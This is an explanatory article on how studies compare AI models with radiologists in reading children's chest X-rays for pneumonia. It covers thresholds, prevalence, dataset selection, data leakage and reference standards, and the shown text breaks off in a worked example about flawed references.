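# Comparing AI with radiologists on children's chest X-rays: how the studies are built and where they mislead

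## What is compared when a model is set against radiologists?

X-rays pass easily through air and poorly through fluid, muscle and bone, so on a chest radiograph, or chest X-ray, healthy lungs look dark while the heart, ribs and spine look pale. Pneumonia is an infection that fills some of the lung's air spaces with fluid, which makes the infected part look paler than it should. Over the past decade, researchers have trained computer programs on thousands of children's radiographs to detect this change. Some then show the same radiographs to both the program and a group of doctors and report which did better. CheXNet, a Stanford model for mostly adult radiographs, made this kind of comparison famous in 2017.

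Pneumonia remains a leading infectious cause of death in children under five. The burden falls mostly on poorer countries, where radiologists, the doctors who specialise in reading medical images, are scarce. *Artificial intelligence in paediatric chest imaging* (Muringathuparambil, Maharaj and colleagues, 2026) describes hospitals where general clinicians read the X-rays, if anyone does. A program that read them well would clearly be useful there.

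Radiologists expect a chest radiograph to confirm or rule out pneumonia, separate viral from bacterial infection, exclude other causes of the symptoms and reveal complications, according to *Guidelines for the use of chest radiographs in community-acquired pneumonia in children* (2017). But the evidence shows that radiographs do not usefully separate viral from bacterial infection. The British Thoracic Society's 2011 guideline advises against any chest radiograph for a child with signs of pneumonia who is not admitted to hospital. Where doctors follow that advice, the children who get a radiograph are mostly the sicker ones.

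### Why a child's chest is harder to read

The thymus, an immune gland behind the breastbone, is large enough in a baby to show up on an X-ray as a pale triangle beside the heart. It is visible within a day of birth and rarely seen after the age of eight, according to *Upfront Thoracic Magnetic Resonance Imaging for the Evaluation of Thymic Lesions* (2024). Someone used to adult X-rays can mistake it for a mass or an enlarged heart, and software may do the same. In *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*, Agarwal, Rau and colleagues (2025) tried a commercial tool for adults on children and suspected that the thymus caused some of its errors.

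The heart also takes up a larger share of a small child's chest than of an adult's. Doctors judge its size by the cardiothoracic ratio, which is the heart's greatest width divided by the greatest inner width of the chest. *Radiological Cardiothoracic Ratio in Evidence-Based Medicine* (2021) gives 0.42 to 0.50 as the normal range. The usual upper limit is about 0.55 for infants and about 0.60 for newborns. A ratio of 0.54 therefore suggests an enlarged heart in a forty-year-old but is within the usual limit for a six-month-old.

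In *Lack of children in public medical imaging data* (2025), Stanley Hua of the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto and colleagues trained models to detect enlarged hearts on four collections of adult radiographs, then tested them on radiographs of healthy children. Among children under eleven, the models gave more false alarms the younger the child was, whichever adult collection they were trained on. Adjusting the contrast of the images did not fix the problem. Models trained on adult images are common because images of children are rare. Public collections hold 128 adult X-ray images for every one of a child, according to AuntMinnie's *Children ‘almost invisible’ in public imaging datasets*, which reported on the published version of the study.

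Chest X-rays are also harder to take in babies, who don't breathe in and hold still on request as adults do. When a baby is taking 60 breaths a minute, the technician has only a fraction of a second to capture the lungs full. Nearly half of the children who need a chest X-ray are too young to cooperate, according to *Performing Chest X-Rays at Inspiration in Uncooperative Children* (2014). Half-empty lungs appear denser on an X-ray, which can look like disease.

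Rotation also causes problems, because a twisted chest shifts the shadows on the film. Students at the University of Leeds learn to check for it by seeing whether the inner ends of the collarbones lie at equal distances from the spine. Muringathuparambil and colleagues found that MedGemma, a Google model that answers questions about medical images in words, detected a swallowed object in the gullet on an upright film but missed the same object on a rotated film of the patient lying down. This is a single case, but it shows the kind of variation that a tidy test set can leave out.

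### From a score to a yes or no

Most of these studies test image classifiers. A classifier gives each radiograph a score for a finding, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the score counts as a yes. That choice affects the model's sensitivity and specificity, and therefore how it compares with radiologists on those measures.

A test set might contain 200 radiographs, 80 showing pneumonia and 120 normal. At the chosen threshold, the model correctly flags 72 of the 80 and wrongly flags 18 of the 120.

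| | Pneumonia | Normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model says yes | 72 | 18 | 90 |
| Model says no | 8 | 102 | 110 |
| Total | 80 | 120 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the model classifies as positive, here 72 of 80, or 90%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it classifies as negative, here 102 of 120, or 85%. Accuracy is the share of all cases that it classifies correctly, here 174 of 200, or 87%.

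Positive predictive value is the share of flagged radiographs that really show the disease. The model flagged 90 radiographs, and 72 of them show pneumonia, so its positive predictive value is 80%. A doctor looking at a flagged film wants this number, but it depends heavily on prevalence, the share of cases in the set that have the disease. Prevalence here is 40%, which is high.

With a lower threshold, the model might find 76 of the 80 cases but raise 36 false alarms, while a higher threshold might reduce these to 60 cases and 6 false alarms. Each threshold gives a pair of sensitivity and specificity values, called an operating point, so this model has operating points at 95% and 70%, at 90% and 85%, and at 75% and 95%. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots all the points the model can reach, with sensitivity on the vertical axis and the false-alarm rate (100% minus specificity)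 on the horizontal axis.

The area under that curve, the AUC, summarizes the model's performance across all thresholds. A model that guesses at random has an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. If straight lines join the three points above to each other and to the corners of the graph, the area under them is about 0.92. The AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen pneumonia film gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal film.

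An AUC can't tell a hospital what will happen on Monday morning, though, because on Monday morning somebody has to use a threshold. Agarwal and colleagues give a good example with real children. They ran Lunit INSIGHT CXR, which scores findings from 0 to 100, on the radiographs of 958 children aged 2 to 14 at a hospital in Freiburg. Of these, 200 had at least one relevant abnormality, such as a patch of dense lung, fluid around the lung or an enlarged heart. (Lunit, the vendor, appears among the authors' affiliations; the paper states that it had no part in the design or analysis.)

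At 15, the vendor's threshold for adults, the tool flagged 175 of the 200 abnormal films and raised 134 false alarms, for a sensitivity of 87.5% and a specificity of 82.3%. At 44.5, the threshold that best suited these children, sensitivity fell to 80.0% and specificity rose to 92.4%, which means 15 more abnormal films missed and about 76 fewer false alarms. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the consequences of each error. A missed abnormality may delay treatment, while a false alarm can lead to needless antibiotics or another dose of radiation. The researchers chose 44.5 using the same 958 children on whom they measured its performance, so it would probably do a little worse on new ones.

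The positive predictive value at the adult threshold was 56.6%, compared with 80% in the invented example, even though sensitivity and specificity were nearly as good. Most of the gap comes from the lower prevalence in Freiburg, which was 20.9%. At that prevalence, the invented model's positive predictive value would drop to about 61%.

### Four parts, any of which can change the winner

A comparison between a model and radiologists has four parts: the radiographs, the reference standard, the readers and the statistic. Changing any one of them can change the result, even if the model stays the same.

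The ages of the children in the radiographs can alone change how well a model appears to perform. At the adult threshold, the Freiburg tool correctly cleared 74% of the healthy children aged two to six and 90% of those aged seven to fourteen, so hospitals that see different age groups would report different results for the same software.

The reference standard, often called "ground truth", is the answer that researchers count as correct for each radiograph. In Freiburg, an experienced radiologist read every film with access to laboratory results, CT scans and the child's history. The team then compared that reading with the original hospital report, and two radiologists settled the disagreements together. Other teams set the standard differently, and this choice can change a model's scores even when its answers stay the same. Suppose a new panel of experts decided that 10 of the model's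 18 false alarms in the earlier example of 200 radiographs did show pneumonia. There would then be 90 cases, of which the model found 82, and 110 normal films, of which it flagged 8. Sensitivity would rise slightly to 91%, specificity would rise more sharply to 93%, and accuracy would go from 87% to 92%.

The people who interpret the radiographs in a study are called readers, and those described as "radiologists" can differ widely in training. On 200 cases from ReXVQA, a set of questions about chest radiographs, MedGemma scored 83.84%, while the best of three radiology residents, who are doctors still in specialist training, scored 77.27%. Muringathuparambil and colleagues, who report these scores, warn against taking them as evidence that the model outperforms specialist chest radiologists or is ready for use in children.

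*Current and emerging artificial intelligence applications in chest imaging* (Schalekamp, Klein and van Leeuwen, 2021) reports that CAD4Kids, a program for detecting pneumonia in children under five, reached an AUC of 0.85, while a reference observer reached 0.98. The Freiburg study measured its tool against a reference standard but not against a human reader, so it cannot show whether a radiologist working from the film alone would have done better. The two tests differ in nearly everything, so they cannot show how much the choice of human reader matters, but they illustrate why a reader of such studies should ask who the model was compared with.

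The result also depends on which statistic is compared. Suppose a radiologist reads the 200 films and finds 68 of the 80 cases, with 6 false alarms. That gives a sensitivity of 85%, a specificity of 95% and an accuracy of 91%. The model has higher sensitivity (90%) but lower accuracy (87%), so a press release could present either one as the winner by choosing which figure to report. The ROC curve gives a fairer comparison because a radiologist who answers yes or no has a single operating point, which can be plotted on the same graph as the model's curve. At the radiologist's specificity of 95%, the model finds only 75% of cases, so the radiologist's point lies above the curve and the radiologist is ahead. Other researchers report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement after subtracting what chance would produce, and this can lead to a different conclusion.

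Many papers don't give enough detail to draw the graph. Zhu, Bak and Gao (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pneumonia*, tabulated recent diagnostic models, most of them for adults, and noted that the threshold was missing for the majority.

### How little there was to go on

Studies of AI for childhood pneumonia long lacked a comparison with radiologists. In *Efficacy of Artificial Intelligence in the Categorisation of Paediatric Pneumonia*, Field, Tam and colleagues (2023) searched the literature in February 2021 and found 114 papers, five of which met their criteria. All five compared algorithms only with one another, not with radiologists.

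Only five studies qualified, partly because each had to distinguish bacterial from viral pneumonia and report at least three of four measures: accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and AUC. *A Research Agenda on Pediatric Chest X-Ray* (Fonseca, Vieira and colleagues, 2020) had already counted 26 studies that applied deep learning, the technique behind most current models, to children's chest radiographs for any purpose.

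Still, the five studies are weaker evidence than their scores suggest. The best sensitivity was 96.3% and the best accuracy 95%, but all five teams used the same public collection from one hospital in Guangzhou, China, so their results are closer to one piece of evidence than to five. Field and colleagues also checked each study for bias in four areas: patient selection, the test itself, the reference standard, and flow and timing. They rated one study at high risk of bias because it left out normal radiographs and another because it had no independent test set.

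Some researchers have called for studies that compare models with radiologists at telling normal, bacterial and viral cases apart. The comparison was overdue, but the task is an odd choice, given the evidence that X-rays don't separate bacterial from viral infection very well.

Later reviews have found more papers but no clear answer. Zubair (2024), in *Clinical applications of artificial intelligence in identification and management of bacterial infection*, pooled ten pneumonia studies, not all clearly in children, and got a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.89. Zubair called the variation between the studies low, but I², the share of that variation that chance does not explain, was above 90%, which is very high, so the averages don't describe any particular model or hospital. *How are adult-trained radiology AI models faring in pediatrics?* (Carey, 2025) reports on a search for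 tests of adult-trained radiology AI in children, which researchers from St. Jude Children's Research Hospital presented at a radiology conference in December 2025. Of more than 2,000 articles, 15 qualified. *AI-driven diagnosis of pneumococcal infections in children*, from September 2026, still describes reference standards, measures and validation methods as too varied for meaningful comparison.

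High scores have become easy to achieve. In *Code-Free Classification of Pediatric Pneumonia on Chest Radiographs* (August 2026), researchers uploaded a public set of children's radiographs to a Google service and, without writing any code, had a model in just over two hours. Its sensitivity and positive predictive value were both 98.6%, but they tested it only on images held back from the same set, and no radiologist took part.

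In *Beyond the human eye*, a short review of pneumonia in infants, Gomes and Pinto (2026) write that the accuracy of AI "rivals human observation". They cite the review by Field and colleagues for this, but its five studies had no human readers.

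## How does the choice of test radiographs shape the score?

Few chest X-rays of children are public, so many teams test their models on the same 5,856 radiographs from the Guangzhou Women and Children's Medical Center in China. All five studies that Field and colleagues reviewed used these radiographs.

### The Guangzhou films

Daniel Kermany of the University of California San Diego and colleagues released the films with their paper *Identifying Medical Diagnoses and Treatable Diseases by Image-Based Deep Learning* (2018). Medical Xpress (2018) reported that the team made the data and software public so that others could improve on them.

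The films show children aged one to five who had an X-ray as part of routine care. The team first removed low-quality and unreadable films. Two physicians then labelled the rest, and a third checked the labels of the test set. It is unclear whether they also used clinical information, according to *Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia using X-ray images*, which gives these counts:

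| | Training set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1,349 | 234 |
| Bacterial pneumonia | 2,538 | 242 |
| Viral pneumonia | 1,345 | 148 |
| Total | 5,232 | 624 |

Most later studies merge the two kinds of pneumonia, which leaves a test set of 390 pneumonia films and 234 normal ones.

The abstract of the 2018 paper doesn't support the claim, made in some later articles, that the study also scored radiologists on pneumonia. In it, Kermany and colleagues claim that their system matched human experts at diagnosing two eye diseases from retinal scans, and they present pneumonia only as a demonstration of the system's "general applicability". The human experts were five ophthalmologists, according to HealthExec's *UCSD researchers develop AI to predict, diagnose eye diseases*. A team whose new model gets 97% of the Guangzhou films right therefore can't cite that abstract as evidence of how radiologists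 would do on them.

### Clear cases and doubtful ones

A model's sensitivity and specificity both depend on how hard the test cases are. It is much easier to tell obvious pneumonia from a clear, healthy chest than to tell faint pneumonia from a healthy chest that looks odd. This change in a test's performance with the mix of cases is called the spectrum effect.

Suppose a model finds 98% of obvious pneumonias and 70% of faint ones. It correctly clears 97% of clean normal films and 75% of confusing normal films, such as a rotated film or one with a large thymus. On a test set of obvious pneumonias and clean normal films, its sensitivity is 98% and its specificity 97%. In a clinic where half of the pneumonias are faint and half of the normal films are confusing, the same model's sensitivity is 84% and its specificity 86%.

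The Guangzhou labels don't record how sure the physicians were, so we can't use them to tell how many of the films are hard. But two features of the collection probably make its films easier to read than those in a clinic. One is the removal of poor images. A hospital can sometimes repeat a bad film, but often a doctor has to decide from the one available. It isn't obvious whether removing such films helps the model or the radiologist more, but it means we can learn little from the result about how either performs on them.

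The other is that every film is labelled either normal or pneumonia. Collapsed lung, fluid from a failing heart and inhaled food can all look like pneumonia on an X-ray, and a children's hospital sees all of them. With only two labels, a model can score well by detecting that a film looks abnormal, even if it can't tell pneumonia from other conditions. Muringathuparambil and colleagues saw this kind of error when they tried MedGemma on a child with confirmed tuberculosis. The model described a "left upper lobe opacity" but did not suggest tuberculosis. On a set like Guangzhou's, that answer would probably count as correct.

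Badly matched groups make the test even easier. *Batch x-ray*, from the Radiological Society of North America's catalogue, is a deliberately flawed dataset that combines pneumonia X-rays of children from Guangzhou with normal X-rays of adults. A model could do well on it just by telling children from adults. The dataset was designed to measure how much such differences between sources affect a model's performance on other X-rays.

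### How common the disease is

Prevalence is a separate matter from difficulty. In the Guangzhou test set it is 62.5%, far higher than in most places where a doctor might want help. Suppose a model has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, and the films are no harder in the clinic than in the test set. Here is what it does with 800 films at each of two prevalences:

| | 62.5% prevalence | 10% prevalence |
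|---|---|---|
| Films with pneumonia | 500 | 80 |
| Pneumonias found | 450 | 72 |
| Healthy films | 300 | 720 |
| False alarms | 30 | 72 |
| Positive predictive value | 94% | 50% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy of calling every film pneumonia | 62.5% | 10% |

At the lower prevalence half of the model's alarms are false, and the accuracy figure gives no hint of it. The general formula is:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

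Accuracy stays at 90% because it is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the shares of sick and healthy children, and here the two are equal. When they differ, accuracy changes with the share of children who are sick. Yalçın, Tanyıldız and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Local and Global Representation Learning for Pediatric Pneumonia Detection*, tested a widely used network called DenseNet121 on the Guangzhou test set. It detected all 390 pneumonias but also flagged 61 of the 234 normal films, about a quarter. Its accuracy was still 90.2%, because only 234 of the 624 films were normal. At 10% prevalence, the same sensitivity and specificity would give an accuracy of about 77% and a positive predictive value of about 30%.

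The prevalence of pneumonia in the X-rays a model will be used on depends partly on which children get X-rayed. A hospital that X-rays only the sicker children will find pneumonia on a larger share of films than one that X-rays every child with a cough.

Differences in prevalence can also look like differences in skill. George Morcos of the University of Maryland and colleagues ran a model trained mainly on adults on all 5,856 Guangzhou films. According to Morton's *Can adult-based AI models apply to pediatric chest x-ray imaging?*, they reported that it did worse on viral pneumonia than on bacterial. Morton gives group totals of 4,363 and 3,076, which fit the overall total only if both groups include the same 1,583 normal films. If so, and if the team used one threshold throughout, the model found 80% of the cases in each group. Its positive predictive value would still have been 81% in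 the bacterial group and 70% in the viral group, because the viral group had fewer pneumonia films but the same normal ones.

### When the best models are a few films apart

Yalçın and colleagues set out to learn whether combining two kinds of network would detect pneumonia better than either alone. EfficientNetV2-S is a convolutional network, which is good at picking up local patterns such as a small pale patch. Swin Transformer-T is better at relating distant parts of an image to each other. The researchers combined the two networks' scores in three ways: a plain average, an average that gave EfficientNetV2-S a weight of 0.6, and a small extra model that learned how to combine them, a method known as stacking. Here are their results on the 624 official test films, with DenseNet121 for comparison:

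| Model | Pneumonias missed (of 390) | False alarms (of 234) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2-S | 4 | 19 | 96.3% |
| Swin Transformer-T | 8 | 17 | 96.0% |
| Plain average | 5 | 14 | 97.0% |
| Weighted average | 5 | 18 | 96.3% |
| Stacking | 2 | 27 | 95.4% |
| DenseNet121 | 0 | 61 | 90.2% |

The plain average came out on top, four films ahead of EfficientNetV2-S. The researchers compared Swin Transformer-T and the three combinations with EfficientNetV2-S and counted the discordant pairs, meaning films that one model got right and the other got wrong. There were between 9 and 18 in each comparison, and none of the differences was statistically significant. (The counts are slightly off. EfficientNetV2-S and the weighted average each got 601 films right, so they can't have differed on 9, an odd number. One film more or less doesn't affect the conclusion.)

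Researchers would call this test saturated because the leading models all do so well that it can no longer separate them. Weaker models, such as DenseNet121, still score noticeably lower. But if a radiologist also got 97% of these films right, the radiologist and the model would each make about 19 errors, and a handful of disputed labels could determine which scored higher.

Small choices by the researchers can affect the score more than the differences between the leading models do. Yalçın and colleagues tried five ways of handling the shortage of normal films in training and kept the one that scored highest on the official test films. Accuracy across the five ranged from 95.8% to 97.0%, a wider gap than the winning model's lead over EfficientNetV2-S. Choosing a method by its test score slightly inflates the final score, since part of the method's advantage may be luck on those particular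 films.

Changing which Guangzhou films a team tests on can have a much larger effect. The same study also used five-fold cross-validation, which divides all 5,856 films into five parts and tests on each part in turn, after training on the other four. DenseNet121, which came seventh of eight models on the official test set, came first in cross-validation with 97.6%. Its specificity rose from 74% to 97%. The official test set, especially its normal films, seems to differ from the rest of the collection. The cause is unclear, but *Classification of pediatric pneumonia using chest X-rays by functional regression* (2020) avoided that test set because others had reported possible problems with its labels.

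Even so, papers routinely compare scores from different splits. *Pediatric Pneumonia Detection from Chest X-Rays* (2026) uses its own test set of 523 films, taken from the training images. A program that called every film pneumonia would score 73% on a random sample of the whole collection, ten points more than on the official test set. *Deep Learning Approach for the Diagnosis of Pediatric Pneumonia* (Hosseinabadi and Rohani, 2026) uses a subset of 1,000 films, again without low-quality images, and reports 92.4% accuracy for its best model. But its table of that model's right and wrong answers shows 137 correct out of 165, or 83%.

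### Films the model may have seen before

A model can also score well because its training data included the children in the test set. In *Automatic Childhood Pneumonia Diagnosis Based on Multi-Model Feature Fusion*, Ouerhani, Hadidi and colleagues (2026) found that the 5,856 Guangzhou films came from 3,257 patients, an average of nearly two per child. Two films of one child show the same ribs and heart, and often the same illness. If one film is in the training set and the other in the test set, the model may classify the test film correctly by recognizing the child instead of detecting the disease. This is a form of data leakage, in which information from the test set reaches the model during training.

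Researchers disagree about whether the official split has this problem. Kermany (2018), in *Large Dataset of Labeled Optical Coherence Tomography (OCT) and Chest X-Ray Images*, says the training and test sets contain different patients. *Comparative analysis of supervised and self-supervised learning* describes a repackaged version of the collection as free of overlap. But Ouerhani and colleagues found some of the same patient IDs in both sets, and so did Shahi and Bagale (2025), in *Weakly Supervised Pneumonia Localization from Chest X-Rays Using Deep Neural Network*. Both sides could be right if the numbering restarts in each folder, so that one ID stands for two different children.

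The official description isn't enough to establish that the training and test X-rays come from different patients, because a similar description was wrong before. An earlier version of the release, *Labeled Optical Coherence Tomography (OCT) and Chest X-Ray Images for Classification* (Kermany, 2018), said that its training and test retinal scans came from independent patients. *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage in deep learning-based classification* (2022) reports a 92% overlap between the training and test scans in that version. The next version had no overlap, and a model tested on it scored lower.

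Yalçın and colleagues looked for identical and nearly identical chest films across the official split and found none, but their check would not catch two X-rays of the same child taken on different days.

Having the same patients in the training and test sets doesn't seem to explain the high scores, though. Shahi and Bagale pooled all the films and split them again so that each patient's films stayed together, and their seven models still got 96% to 98% right. Ouerhani and colleagues did the same and got 97.6%. These results make leakage less of a worry within the Guangzhou collection, but they don't show how a model trained on it will do elsewhere, which a test in Nigeria examined.

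Many teams don't take this precaution. *Code-Free Classification of Pediatric Pneumonia on Chest Radiographs* let Google's service split the films at random and warns that leakage may have inflated its score. It says patient identifiers were unavailable, although Kermany describes the file names as containing them.

Leakage can also occur when one collection reuses films from another. To show that their method worked beyond Guangzhou, Ouerhani and colleagues tested it on a public set of 576 COVID-19 films, 4,273 pneumonia films and 1,583 normal ones. The pneumonia and normal counts exactly match those of the Guangzhou collection. The set is very likely that collection with COVID-19 films added, in which case the model had trained on most of the films in it.

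Newer general models may have been trained on the Guangzhou test films, because developers use huge amounts of material from the internet, where the films and their answers have been available since 2018. Each file name contains the label ("NORMAL", "virus" or "bacteria"), according to *Privacy-preserving Machine Learning for Medical Image Classification* (2021). TensorFlow, a popular software library for machine learning, also offers shrunken copies of the 624 test films for download. A model trained on these films would have an advantage over a radiologist reading them for the first time. Their availability doesn't prove that a given model was trained on them, but outsiders can't rule it out unless the developer discloses the training data. Without that disclosure, a high score on these films is weak evidence of how well a general model reads X-rays.

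### Samples closer to a clinic

*PediCXR* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) avoids some of these problems. It contains 9,125 radiographs of children under ten from a hospital archive in Phu Tho, Vietnam. Each child has only one film, so no child can be in both the training and the test set. The labels cover 15 diagnoses instead of one. About 65% of the test films show no abnormality, and 12% are labelled as bronchitis, a condition that the Guangzhou labels don't include.

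An early model tested on 777 of these films reached an AUC of 0.709, with a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 58%. Yalçın and colleagues' combined models reached an AUC of 0.99 on the Guangzhou test set. Harder films alone can't account for the gap, because the early model was also several years older and had to detect several diseases. PediCXR doesn't fully match clinical practice either. Its creators also removed low-quality images, and a single radiologist labelled each film without knowing anything about the child's condition.

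A consecutive sample comes closer. Researchers include all eligible films in the order the hospital made them, so they can't favour clear cases, even by accident. Agarwal and colleagues did this in Freiburg.

| | Guangzhou test set | PediCXR test set | Freiburg sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 624 | 1,397 | 958 |
| Ages | 1 to 5 | Under 10 | 2 to 14 |
| Selection | Normal or pneumonia, poor films removed | Hospital archive, poor films removed | Consecutive |
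| Abnormal films | 62.5%, all pneumonia | About 35%, any diagnosis | 20.9%, any relevant finding |

At the adult threshold, the commercial tool's sensitivity and specificity in Freiburg were both below 90%. Muringathuparambil and colleagues report that CAD4Kids had a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 80% at a large hospital in a poorer country, and that its performance varied with whether the child had been exposed to HIV. The programs and their tasks differ, so these figures can't show how much any one program's accuracy would fall outside a tidy test set. But they are well below 97%, and are probably a better guide to what a hospital should expect.

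Other public collections were built for other purposes. Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2021) tested a model on two of these, both from the World Health Organization, in *Deep learning for classification of pediatric chest radiographs by WHO's standardized methodology*.

Researchers have a good reason for not always using consecutive films. If one film in ten shows pneumonia, experts must label about 3,900 films to find 390 cases, and radiologists in the comparison must then read them all. Adding extra pneumonia cases avoids most of that work. It does little harm to the estimate of positive predictive value, because anyone can put a clinic's own prevalence into the formula above. But if the test set leaves out the difficult films, such as faint pneumonias and confusing normals, no calculation can recover how the model or the radiologists would have done on them.

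## Where does the "right answer" come from?

After a team chooses its radiographs, someone has to decide which ones show disease. Most teams rely on radiologists' opinions. They either ask radiologists to label the images for the study or take labels from the reports radiologists wrote when they first read them. Some teams instead use discharge diagnoses, billing codes or laboratory results, though these have their own problems.

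### Asking radiologists to label the images

The cheapest reference standard is one radiologist's opinion, which PediCXR uses. Testing a model against it measures how closely the model agrees with that radiologist, including the radiologist's habits. If the radiologist calls every faint shadow pneumonia, a model that is more cautious about diagnosing it will appear to miss cases.

A majority vote of three readers reduces the effect of such habits. If each reader is wrong on 10% of films and their errors are unrelated, the majority is wrong on only 2.8%. In practice the gain is smaller, because when a pneumonia is so faint that one radiologist misses it, the other two often will too. In *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2018) used a vote of three chest specialists as the reference for CheXNeXt, a later Stanford model. They compared the model with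 nine other readers on 420 films.

Researchers can also ask the panel to discuss its disagreements until it reaches a consensus. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, tested whether this produces a more repeatable answer than a vote. They gave 1,100 chest radiographs from five Indian hospitals (median patient age 53) to two panels, and three radiologists from each panel read every film. The radiologists first answered alone, then saw one another's anonymous comments and answered again. The table shows how well the two panels agreed at each stage, on a scale where 0 means no reliability and 1 means perfect agreement.

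| Finding | One reader from each panel | Majority votes | Discussed consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airspace opacity | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Fluid in the lungs (edema) | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

Airspace opacity, a pale area where something has filled the lung's air spaces, is the finding closest to pneumonia. Voting helped with it a good deal, but discussion added nothing. Discussion helped with fractures because readers who had overlooked a broken rib usually accepted it once a colleague pointed it out. With opacities, the readers had often all seen the same area but disagreed about what it was. In one case, the two panels discussed the same possible pneumothorax (air leaking around the lung) and reached opposite conclusions.

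A consensus panel's answer is what one group of radiologists could agree on from the film, and a second group would not always agree with it. When the panel discusses the film instead of voting, a confident member may sway the rest. Duggan and colleagues hid the readers' names from one another to reduce this risk.

### Taking the answer from a report

A hospital radiologist usually has more information than a panel that sees only the images. MIMIC-CXR is a public collection of 377,110 chest radiographs from a Boston hospital, where radiologists could see a short summary of the patient's condition, the reason for the examination and any earlier images (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019, *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs*).

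Suppose a three-year-old has a pale patch at the base of the right lung. A panel that sees only the film may label it "opacity", since pneumonia is only one possible cause. The hospital radiologist, who knows that the child has had a fever and a cough for four days, may write "pneumonia". Neither label is mistaken, because the panel described what can be seen on the film and the radiologist interpreted it using the child's history. A model that gets only the image can fairly be tested on what can be seen, but the doctor treating the child wants to know what the film means for that child.

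The child's medical history can also mislead. A radiologist who expects pneumonia may be quicker to see it, and may leave out findings that don't matter to the doctor who ordered the X-ray.

Large collections use software to turn reports into labels, which adds another source of error because the software can misread the text. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes two experts who checked the labels of 120 images from CheXpert, a Stanford collection labeled this way. At least one expert disagreed with the label on 70 images. In 64 of these, the original report supported the expert, so the software had extracted the wrong label from a correct report.

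Even human annotators struggle to label uncertain wording. Under the labelling rules for MIMIC-CXR, "likely representing pneumonia" counts as positive, according to *Can Rule-Based Insights Enhance LLMs for Radiology Report Classification?* (2024). Annotators labelled phrases such as "minimal if any pleural effusion" inconsistently.

Studies disagree about how much the choice between images and reports matters. In *Automated abnormality classification of chest radiographs using deep convolutional neural networks* (2020), a vote of three radiologists on whether each film was simply normal or abnormal matched the original report for 98% of 1,344 films. But in *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (2019), a second group of radiologists judged the image abnormal despite a normal report in 24% of 1,000 studies, and normal despite an abnormal report in 20%. The results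 probably differ in large part because the teams chose different films, since subtle findings caused many of the disagreements in the 2019 paper.

### The same patients, labelled twice

The most detailed comparison of labels from images and labels from reports is *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, July 2026), which used 650 chest radiographs and their reports from Cambridge University Hospitals. Two consultant radiologists labelled the images without seeing the reports or the patients' histories, and a senior radiologist settled their disagreements. The same two consultants separately labelled the reports without seeing the images. The team also labelled 735 studies from MIMIC-CXR in a similar way, but without the senior radiologist.

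The paper gives no age range for either group. *RoentMod* (2026) used 44,642 MIMIC-CXR patients aged 18 or over, with a mean age of 56, which suggests that at least two-thirds of the patients in MIMIC-CXR are adults. The results are therefore best treated as evidence about adults.

In the Cambridge set, 469 of 794 positive image labels (59%) were negative in the reports, and 245 of 618 positive report labels (40%) were negative on the images. Report labels counted as negative even when the report never mentioned the finding. Of the 165 images labelled positive for atelectasis, or partly collapsed lung, 123 had no positive label in the report. The consultant whose report labels the team used for this count found only two reports in the whole set that explicitly ruled atelectasis out, so nearly all of the 123 didn't mention it. The 794 matches the paper's table only if it includes 121 images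 labelled "no finding". Without them, the 59% would fall to about 53%.

Agreement varied a lot by finding. The figures below are values of Cohen's kappa, and the last column uses the first consultant's report labels.

| Finding | Two radiologists labelling images | Two radiologists labelling reports | Images against reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lung | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| Lung opacity (any pale area) | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.43 |
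| Consolidation | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.22 |
| Atelectasis | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.23 |

Consolidation, in which fluid or pus fills the air spaces, is the typical sign of pneumonia. The two consultants almost always agreed on whether a report described it, yet the labels from the reports barely matched the labels from the images. High agreement about what a report says shows that its wording is clear, but the radiologist who wrote it could still be wrong.

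The senior radiologist attributed many of the disagreements to the missing patient history. Without it, one person labels a patch "consolidation" and another labels it "opacity". Labels can differ even within a single report. In MIMIC-CXR, labels taken from the findings section and labels taken from the impression section had a kappa of only 0.20 for atelectasis.

The team then scored 34 models against both kinds of label. For consolidation, the model that ranked first on the image labels (AUC 0.90) ranked 13th on the report labels (AUC 0.77). For atelectasis, the top model on the report labels ranked ninth on the image labels. For fluid around the lung, the ranking hardly changed.

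These drops in rank reflect small differences in AUC. The best AUC for consolidation on the report labels was 0.81, and the model in 13th place was only 0.04 behind, with overlapping margins of error. Across all 34 models, the two rankings for consolidation were still similar, with a correlation of about 0.88. The choice of reference mattered most among the strong models, which are the ones a hospital would be choosing between. Fytas and colleagues compared the models only with one another, so their study doesn't show that changing the reference can reverse the order of a model and a radiologist. A short calculation shows how that could happen.

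### How a flawed reference can pick the wrong winner

Suppose the reference standard is wrong on 100 of 1,000 radiographs. A radiologist is truly right on 950, with errors unrelated to the reference's. A model is truly right on 900, but it makes the same mistake as the reference on 50 of the radiographs the reference gets wrong.

| | Radiologist | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Truly right | 950 | 900 |
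| Right, and the reference is right | 855 | 850 |
| Wrong, and the reference is wrong too | 5 | 50 |
| Matches the reference | 860 (86%) | 900 (90%) |

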